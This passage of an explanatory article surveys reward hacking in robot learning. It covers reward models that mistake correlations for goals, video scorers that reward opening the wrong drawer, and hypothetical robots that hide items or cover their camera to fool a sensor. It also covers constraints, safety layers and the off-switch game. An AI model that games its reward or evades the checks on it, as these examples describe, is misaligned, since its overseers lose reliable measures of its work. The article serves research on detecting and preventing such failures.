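- Pick up, carry, take back to the table: 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, and the robot can start again

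With a limit of 30 steps and no discounting, the robot can go round nine times and then put the cup away, for a return of 9 + 3 = 12. Without a limit, its best strategy is never to put the cup away, like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. A scolding of −2 would cancel the gain from each round.

People often give feedback that would let a learner collect reward by going in circles. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to respond to single moves by virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. The responses ranged from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six of the 39 people gave responses that would have let a dog gain reward overall by repeating a loop. In one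 loop, a dog could walk up the path and return to the start through the garden, earning an average of 1.20 per round after punishments were subtracted.

Each move in that experiment involved a different dog, so participants could not see a dog going round in circles. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained a single dog, which learned from their responses over ten rounds of up to ten steps. Participants could earn a bonus if their dog performed well. Some dogs used ordinary reward-maximising algorithms, while others used an algorithm that treats praise as a message that a move was correct and infers which behaviour the teacher wants. By the final round, both kinds had generally learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated praise as a message consistently went into the house, while the others collected praise on the path.

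Every reward-maximising algorithm learned the task when a simulated teacher gave the dog a large reward for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. People didn't reliably switch to this kind of feedback, even when they could see the dog pacing. They do eventually give less praise. In another experiment, where the dog improved on a fixed schedule, the long loop no longer earned a clearly positive net reward after the dog had performed perfectly for seven rounds, although participants were still praising some of the steps.

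These experiments were games with imaginary dogs and, in one version by Ho and colleagues, imaginary children, but none used robots. If the result carries over to robots, two remedies are to teach people to give better rewards and to change how the algorithm uses their responses. The laundry-folding system π\*0.6 avoids the loop in both ways, because its judges give only one label per attempt and it imitates an expert's corrections instead of counting them as points.

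### Accurate predictions, bad robots

Comparisons have their own weakness, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a computer, not a person, compared 52,326 pairs of attempts and used the true reward to choose the better one in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, trained a robot on the model for a million steps, and measured how often it succeeded. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

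| Task | New choices predicted correctly | Success after training on the reward model | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour, so poor training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the reward model gave 277 points to the robot trained on it and would have given 124 to the robot that fed the person properly.

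The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Almost all of the example attempts approached the mouth from the front. If the spoon's position is +10 when it is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 cm behind, then a lower number nearly always meant a better attempt in the examples. The reward model therefore learned that lower is better, when it should have learned that closer to 0 is better. The two rules rank positions differently only when the spoon goes past the mouth. There were almost no examples of this, and training on the reward model moved the robot there.

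The reaching arm folded up and spun at high speed. The true reward for that task doesn't depend on speed, but the fast-moving arms in the examples happened to do slightly better, and the reward model learned that correlation. When the researchers removed such irrelevant measurements from the model's input, the arm did far better. This didn't help the feeding robot, because its problem came from a measurement that the model needed. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the problem to a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a program learns to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

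Leaving out a measurement can be just as harmful. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when the reward model received information about the food, and in 4.0% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. Robots also performed much worse when the researchers reversed one choice in ten to simulate mistakes, or imitated other human habits such as skipping pairs in which both attempts were bad, even though the reward models still predicted new choices well.

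A developer who checked only prediction accuracy would have approved all three reward models. The test choices came from the same kind of attempts as the training choices, so hardly any of them involved a spoon behind a head.

Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the robot, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new ones as the robot's behaviour changed. That difference may matter more than the number of comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the results were often strange. In the table tennis game Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on for ever. Anyone shown a clip of a spoon behind a person's head would reject it, and the reward model could learn from that choice. It is less clear that this would have helped the scratching robot, which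 kept failing even with more data, a larger reward model and error-free choices. It improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made signal that a scratch had taken place.

### Mistakes that more judges can correct

Human judgement is most useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write it down, as with the backflip. People who watch a robot can also reject behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, such as the tidying robot throwing a cloth over its camera.

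Asking more people helps with random mistakes. If each judge independently picks the wrong clip one time in ten, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three watch the simulated hand from the same misleading angle, they will probably all think they see a grasp. Similarly, three teachers who all praise progress along the path will create the same loop as one. To fix such shared errors, developers have to change what the judges can see or how the algorithm uses their answers. A robot whose reward is a person's reaction might also learn to influence that reaction, which is a particular concern for robots used in care.

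Judging also has to continue for as long as training keeps producing new behaviour. For a simulated backflip, this took one person less than an hour. It is harder for a robot that practises long household jobs every day, and some developers now leave much of the scoring to models that process video.

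## Can a model that watches video judge the robot?

A video reward model can do the labelling that people did for the laundry-folding system π\*0.6. It takes camera images of an attempt and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and scores the attempt. Developers usually build one from a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes images and text and answers in text.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) says that the work of labelling attempts or tuning hand-written rewards has greatly limited reinforcement learning on real robots. A model that could score attempts at any task someone can describe would remove the need for both.

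General-purpose vision-language models often make too many mistakes to judge a robot without further training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), such a model scored a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task and often marked the task as successful before the robot had finished. The scores rose as the robot trained, but it never completed the task. To address this, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the model's written scoring instructions.

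### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues instead trained models specifically for scoring. Most public recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them would see few examples that deserve a low score. The researchers therefore created failed examples from the successful ones. Sometimes they kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Other times they cut the video before the robot finished. Each example got a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). They used about 45,000 examples to train two versions of an open vision-language model, RoboReward 4B and the larger RoboReward 8B.

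They then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. RoboReward 8B was wrong by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics. Newer general models may do better. Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

The researchers also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with these success rates over 20 trials each:

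| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In separate simulated tests, robots trained with more accurate reward models performed better, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of recordings is a good indicator of how useful it will be in training.

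*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) learns from over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Deciding whether a failed attempt deserves a progress score of 30% or 40% is hard, but judging that a successful one was better is easy, so the model learns to pick the better of two videos as well as to estimate progress and recognise success. The researchers also played parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model to lower its score when a robot undoes its work. They paired other videos with instructions for the wrong task, for which the correct progress score was zero.

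On recordings from new scenes, Robometer ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts more accurately than RoboReward, scoring 0.64 against 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. A real robot arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% after practice with Robometer, compared with 55% after practice with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give the highest score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which training then reinforced.

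### The wrong drawer

Robometer had a similar fault. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested it with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If it didn't, and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure. The researchers read the drawers' positions from the simulator, so these counts did not depend on Robometer's scores.

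The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with different rewards, using 5,040 practice attempts per run. For comparison, some runs used the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for the first and last rows and three for the others.

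| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five runs with Robometer's success score. With the completion signal, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

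The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of 120 trials before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained policies has a wide 95% interval, about 4 to 25 points, that excludes zero.

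### Why the usual checks miss it

Before using a reward model, developers check that it scores successes above failures. During training, they check that the robot succeeds more often. Robometer passed both checks.

A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Robometer this was 0.850 overall, but 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is much higher because only 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures (17%) involved the wrong drawer. The probability was 0.914 for the other 83%, most of which were easy to recognise because the robot made little progress. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

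The researchers scored the same recordings again with different instructions to see how much the instruction mattered. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of action but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. Its training data included videos of entirely different tasks as examples of failure. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos of the right action performed on another object in the same scene.

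A rising success rate can hide unintended behaviour, because training can turn some poor attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. In runs from a second starting policy, the researchers compared the same test situations before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while the overall success rate rose.

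### Which outcomes become more common?

Many training methods raise the reward while penalising the policy for moving too far from where it started. For the policy that balances the two best, there is an exact rule:

p(outcome) ∝ p₀(outcome) × e^(r/β)

Here p₀ is the outcome's share before training, r is its score, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back, with a larger β meaning gentler training. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Strictly, the rule applies to each individual attempt, but average scores are enough to show how it works. With β = 0.5, it gives:

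| Outcome | Share before | Average score r | e^(r/0.5) | Share × e^(r/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 48% |

This table is an illustration, not Luo and colleagues' calculation. It ignores the spread of scores within each outcome, and the choice of β = 0.5 is arbitrary. The real shares after training were about 25% for the wrong drawer and 27% for success, but any match with the table isn't evidence for the rule, since a different β would have given different numbers. Luo and colleagues ran a better test by reweighting all 512 attempts individually and choosing β to match the increase in Robometer's score. This predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. The measured rises, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0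 and 10.2. The rule underestimated the increase in wrong-drawer failures, perhaps because it can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while training can also produce new ones.

In the drawer task, the average score over all attempts was 0.32. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its own average score is above this. Opening the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, so it could become more common without scoring higher than success. The same reasoning suggests that a more competent robot would be at less risk. If the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts and the two kinds of failure made up 5% each, the average score over all attempts would be about 0.62, and wrong-drawer failures would become slightly rarer.

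Under strong training, the robot comes to produce mostly the highest-scoring outcome. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that shaped the robot's movements. Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures above successes. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a change that a developer would notice.

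### A prediction about red cubes

The researchers also tested the rule on a task where they could make predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy usually took the place of stacking the right cube. The result therefore depended on whether wrong stacks scored higher than correct ones, not on whether they scored above the average of all attempts. When the decoy was almost the same red, Robometer scored stacks higher if the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

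| Layout | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the second position | More | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy in the first position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the second position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the layout where wrong stacks rose to 69%, training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them, so the layout alone did not cause the wrong stacks.

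For the mixed layout, the researchers also had to assume that the policy would learn one preference for a position and apply it to both decoys. Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot had stacked when the decoy was blue, and the combined scores favoured the position of the right cube. If the researchers had applied the rule to each decoy separately, they would have wrongly predicted that the near-red decoy would replace more of the correct stacks. So the rule works only if one knows which choices the policy can make independently.

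### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a four-step check:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. In the drawer task, these are all attempts, and in the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

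The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and for a real robot a person can label that many videos by hand. The check gave the right answer in all nine cases the researchers tried, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It would also have given a warning on the physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, against 0.10 for all attempts.

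The check covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Whoever labels the attempts needs a category for each failure, such as opening the wrong drawer, and a policy may learn new behaviour during training.

### Putting the other drawers back

If a reward model fails the check, gentler training only slows the growth in wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues instead change the images that the model scores. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks like one in which no drawer moved. The average score for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

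Training on these scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking layout where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

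The researchers also tried a simpler fix, giving no reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer at least that far, so the rule also withheld reward from most successes. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" didn't work either, because wrong-drawer failures then usually ranked above successes.

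The successful repair requires a simulator that can move objects back and a person to specify which objects the instruction refers to. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocked over a vase while opening the right drawer, the program would stand the vase up again before scoring. The repair removes the reward for disturbing other objects but adds no penalty for doing so.

The evidence has other limits. The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a physical robot. The starting policies were weak, and the partly open upper drawer may have made that mistake especially easy. In the restricted experiments with 24 noise sequences, which also used an older reward model called LIV, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 settings. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Still, the comparison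 with the completion signal is well controlled, and the results on the physical arm are consistent with those from simulation.

### The same video, worded differently

Robometer's scores depended too little on which drawer the instruction named. Models can also score the same video differently when the instruction is reworded without changing the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots, each paired with about nine equivalent instructions. One model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

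The researchers counted how often a recording got a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another. When they only replaced words with synonyms, this happened for 15% of recordings with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 3% with either RoboReward model. When they described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse, the figures were 30% for GPT-5.1, 9% for RoboReward 4B and 11% for RoboReward 8B. One small Gemini model gave both failing and passing scores to 61% of recordings. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent.

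A recording counts if there is even one contradiction among nine wordings, so these figures are higher than the chance that a single rewording changes the verdict. For GPT-5.1, that chance was 10% on the hardest rewrites. The comparison may also favour RoboReward, because the recordings come from its developers' test collection. Consistent scores can still be wrong, as RoboReward was one of the models that taught the robot to open the wrong drawer.

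### Rewarding only confident progress

Developers can also withhold reward when the model is unsure. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model too often judged attempts successful. Accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false successes in a check of 40 hand-labelled attempts. A threshold does not filter out confident mistakes, however. Robometer's recipe ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In the restricted drawer experiments, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

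*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written instruction with a video of one successful demonstration. A program cuts the video into short overlapping clips and gives each a progress value based on its place in the sequence. As the robot practises, the program finds the clip that best matches its latest movements. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and lies further along than any earlier confident match, and 0 otherwise. Repeating a step therefore earns nothing, which prevents the robot from collecting reward the way the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles.

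Yang and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot. After 90 practice attempts per task, the robot succeeded in this many of 30 trials:

| Task | Before practice | Reward for success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between the arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

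The confidence threshold seems to matter. In one comparison of a successful and a failed folding attempt, RARM gave the failure half as much reward as the success. When Robometer supplied the progress estimates, the failure earned 88% as much as the success. Without the threshold, RARM gave the failure almost twice as much reward as the success.

Robometer did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. Lee, Liang and Yang and their colleagues each found their own model best, but they tested on different robots and tasks, so their results don't reliably rank the models. Yang and colleagues also report success rates, which could hide an increase in wrong-object failures. Only one trial failed in their drawer task, so this can't be a large problem there, but it could be in their other tasks. RARM may also work less well if the scene looks very different from the demonstration, or if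 the task repeats a step several times.

Liang's and Yang's teams both point out that ordinary camera images don't show contact forces. A robot that squeezes a cup too hard could therefore get full marks until the cup visibly cracks.

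## What keeps unwanted behaviour in check?

When engineers discourage something with a penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it, as it did for the can-collecting robot. A constraint is a limit on behaviour that engineers state separately from the reward, so that more reward cannot buy it off. The training program counts a cost, such as the number of items the robot hides, and looks for the policy π that solves

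maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected total cost and b the limit.

One common method, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, applied to a walking humanoid, turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the program set its size. Training maximises J_R − λ(J_C − b), where λ is called the multiplier. After each round the program updates it:

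λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − b))

Here β is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

The tidying robot receives a reward of 1.7 for pushing an item under the sofa and 1.0 for putting it away. Suppose the engineers install a sensor under the sofa, count each item it detects as one violation, and set the limit to zero. Hiding an item earns 0.7 more than putting it away, so the robot does better by hiding items until λ, the penalty per hidden item, exceeds 0.7. With β = 0.1 and five hidden items per round, λ rises by 0.5 each round and passes 0.7 in the second round.

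If the sensor detects only one hidden item in five, each hidden item adds an average of 0.2 detections. The penalty per detection, λ, therefore has to exceed 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 to outweigh the 0.7 advantage of hiding an item. The program reaches this value after 36 rounds without being given the sensor's detection rate. With a fixed penalty of 1 per detected item, hiding would still have had an advantage of 0.5.

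The limit of zero matters because if the engineers allowed one detected item per attempt, the robot could hide all five in some attempts and still comply on average. But no value of λ keeps the robot from throwing a cloth over the camera, because then nothing lies under the sofa. Covering the camera still returns 9.9, compared with 5.0 for tidying, so the robot could obey the constraint and leave everything on the floor.

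### Constraints on walking robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with more than ten constraints and only three reward terms. They argued mainly that constraints are more convenient to set than rewards. An engineer can copy a joint's limit from the robot's technical description, whereas a reward weight has no physical meaning and takes trial and error to set. They avoided the multiplier method, which they describe as sensitive to its settings and often unstable in training.

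Huang and colleagues used a multiplier on BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall that weighs 4.8 kg. They limited its motors to 60 joules per 24-second attempt, an average of 2.5 watts, and added a constraint that its left and right sides should move symmetrically. To compare methods on the real robot, they chose recordings with similar speeds, about 0.12 m/s. The motors used 1.7 watts on average with this method, 3.9 with a policy trained on an energy penalty instead, and 9.1 with a conventional planning method. In simulation they had tried many weights for the penalty, but small ones saved little energy and large ones made the robot fall.

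Huang and colleagues still needed trial and error to find the 60-joule limit. They trained policies with five limits from 20 to 100 joules and compared the results. When they added constraints on self-collision, foot clearance and the speed of the feet at contact, attempts ended much sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the limit on self-collision. They suspect that a humanoid, which often balances on one small foot, has far fewer acceptable ways of moving than a four-legged robot.

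In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues trained Unitree's G1 without a multiplier. When a joint comes close to its limit, the training program calculates the return as if the attempt might end then, which would forfeit all later reward. If the rest of the attempt would earn 10 points, a 25% chance of ending lowers the return by 2.5. The chance is zero up to 70% of the limit, then rises towards certainty for large violations. The researchers took the limits from measurements of an existing walking policy and made them much tighter for the arms than for the legs, which have to react to uneven ground.

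On the real G1, the upper-body joints accelerated at an average of 1.75 rad/s² under the new policy, compared with 3.82 under a policy trained with penalties for jerky commands. The difference in the legs was small, at 10.72 compared with 11.37. With a 1.2 kg weight in the robot's hand, the new policy finished every run without help, while an operator had to step in to keep the comparison policy stable.

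Enforcing the rule more strictly hurt performance. A steeper version of the rule halved the already rare violations of the arms' acceleration limit, but the robot's error in following the commanded speed grew from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s. When the rule took effect at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training collapsed and violations became far more common. *CaT* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reported that learning failed completely when training enforced the constraints too harshly.

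These results show that constraints can control energy and jerkiness, which the engineers already knew about and could measure. They are weaker evidence that constraints prevent reward hacking. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that doesn't capture the real objective.

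### A cleaning robot with a rug

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) ran a small experiment to test a constraint-style penalty on reward hacking. The simulated room has 25 squares, four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts squares without visible dirt. After training on this reward alone, the robot covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin.

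Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covered patch and 1 for ending the attempt with dirt still on board. The multiplier stayed at 2, so strictly speaking this was a fixed penalty. The new policy covered no patches and delivered two of the four. Osei describes it as free of both tricks, but the published accounts show a cost of 1. Since no patches were covered, the robot must have finished with one undelivered load.

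In this room, every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has gone into the bin, under a rug or into the robot. The number of tricks therefore exactly equals the gap between apparent and real cleaning. If a program stopped the robot after K tricks, all but at most K of the patches that had disappeared would be in the bin. That guarantee depends on a complete list of tricks, which is possible when the robot has six actions but hard in a living room.

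The second robot also learned from demonstrations of genuine cleaning, which the first robot did not have. These made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level. This suggests that the penalty removed the reason to cover dirt, while the demonstrations taught the robot to clean. Osei tested only one room layout.

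### Caps on force, speed and space

A constraint in training makes violations rarer, but the finished policy can still violate it. In simulation, Panchal and colleagues' preferred policy exceeded the upper-body acceleration limit in 0.10% of steps. At 50 decisions a second, that is about three times a minute. Engineers who need a firmer limit can put a safety layer between the policy and the motors. This separate program or circuit changes any command outside fixed bounds. If the policy's command for a joint is 3 radians per second and the cap is 1.5, the motor receives 1.5.

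A limit on where a robot may go has to act early, since a moving robot can't stop at once. One simple rule lets the robot cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance to a boundary in each step. If it starts 100 cm away, it may move 20 cm closer, then 16, then 12.8, so it never crosses the boundary. Such rules are called barriers. Singha mentions them alongside "shielding", in which a monitor prevents unsafe actions.

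A speed cap applies to any policy, including one that has learned to exploit its reward, so engineers can test the layer that enforces it separately from the policy. Halving an arm's top speed cuts its maximum kinetic energy to a quarter, whatever the policy does. This guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the motors respond as expected and someone chose the right bounds. It is also harder to give for a robot that has to balance. Cutting the power brings many robot arms to a safe stop, but a humanoid like the G1 would fall over, possibly onto someone. A speed cap might also block a quick step needed to prevent a fall.

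A safety layer does not control which task a robot chooses. The tidying robot can push toys under the sofa slowly and gently without leaving its permitted area, and it can lay the cloth over the camera just as gently. A force cap would limit how hard a robot grips a mug of hot tea, but it would not stop the robot from handing the mug to a toddler.

Adding the layer only after training creates another difficulty, because the policy was not trained with its commands being altered. If the layer is active during training, the policy can adapt to it but may also come to rely on it, for example by driving at full speed towards every boundary.

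### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, proposed treating the reward as a clue to what its designer wanted, whereas the remedies described so far accept the reward as written and restrict what the robot may do. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt paths to reach a target. None of the training maps contains lava, so the designer doesn't think of it and leaves it out of the reward. On a new map, a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

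The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. For each possible goal, the chance that a designer would write a particular reward is taken to be

P(written reward | goal) ∝ e^(β × J_goal)

where J_goal measures how well the resulting policy would serve that goal on the training maps, and β says how reliably designers choose good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

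P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | goal) × P(goal)

Two goals that differ only in how they value lava fit the written reward equally well, because the environment it was written for had no lava. The program therefore remains as uncertain about lava as before. If it plans for the worst case among the goals that are still plausible, the robot drives around the lava.

The tidying robot shows how this could work. Suppose the engineers wrote their reward for a bare room where the cupboard was the only place out of view. "Out of view" and "in the cupboard" then explain their choice equally well. In a new room with a sofa, the two goals give different returns:

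| Possible goal | Put everything in the cupboard | Push everything under the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Items out of view | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Items in the cupboard | 5.0 | −1.5 |

The cupboard has the better worst case, 5.0 against −1.5. If both goals are equally likely, it also has the better average, 5.0 against 3.5. The sofa has the better average only if the probability of "out of view" is above 65%.

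But someone must first put "in the cupboard" on the list of possible goals. If every goal on the list is a variation on being out of view, the calculation will never select the cupboard. The robot's sensors must also distinguish the cupboard from the space under the sofa. Planning for the worst case has a drawback too, because a robot that avoids everything new will avoid a harmless carpet as well as lava. The program must also compute the policy that each alternative reward would have produced, which is feasible on a small map but takes a lot of computation for a robot arm.

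The assumption that designers choose rewards carefully is also doubtful, since many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote faulty ones. A program built on this assumption could treat a designer's mistake as a preference.

### When the robot can ask

A person near the robot can keep supplying information after the designer has written the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. The person and the robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot's best strategy may therefore include watching, asking or waiting to be corrected.

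Their later paper *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains why deferring can pay. Let U be the unknown value of an action to the person. If the robot acts, it gets U on average. If it proposes the action and lets the person veto it, bad cases count as zero:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose moving some papers off a desk is worth +1 with a probability of 70% and −1 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, it gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If it first asks a person who always answers correctly, and leaves the papers alone when the answer is no, it gets 0.7, minus a penalty for the interruption. If the person is wrong in a fraction e of cases, asking is worth 0.7 − e before the penalty, so the robot does better by ignoring them once e exceeds 30%. A robot whose program assigns a probability of 100% to one outcome also gains nothing by asking, even if that outcome is wrong.

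Singha criticises assistance games for their strong assumptions about human rationality. The experiments with virtual dogs support this concern and suggest that how a program interprets people's responses matters a great deal.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues programmed a robot arm to treat a person's push as information about how to do the task. An ordinary controller would treat the push as a disturbance and return to its old path. In their user study, learning from pushes led to better performance with less effort from the person. The program adjusted the importance of features that the researchers had already chosen, so the study did not test whether a robot can discover a goal that nobody listed.

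### Staying close to a trusted policy

Engineers can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how much training may change the robot's behaviour to increase it. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted base policy. Their measure, χ² (chi-squared), compares how often each policy takes each action in each situation. Raising an action's share from 1% to 10% adds 0.01 × (10 − 1)² = 0.81 to the measure, while raising it from 50% to 59% adds only about 0.016. The penalty becomes infinite if the robot does anything the trusted policy never did. In theory, then, a robot whose trusted policy always used the cupboard could not learn to cover the camera, but it also could not learn to use a better shelf.

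*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further and plans for the worst plausible goal. It considers every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and trains for the one that would make the new policy look worst. If p is the policy's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, its gain on the true reward is at least

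r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

With p = 1 and χ² = 2, this guarantees a gain of 0.46 when r is 0.9. When r is 0.6, the result is −0.2, so the policy might be worse than the one it replaced.

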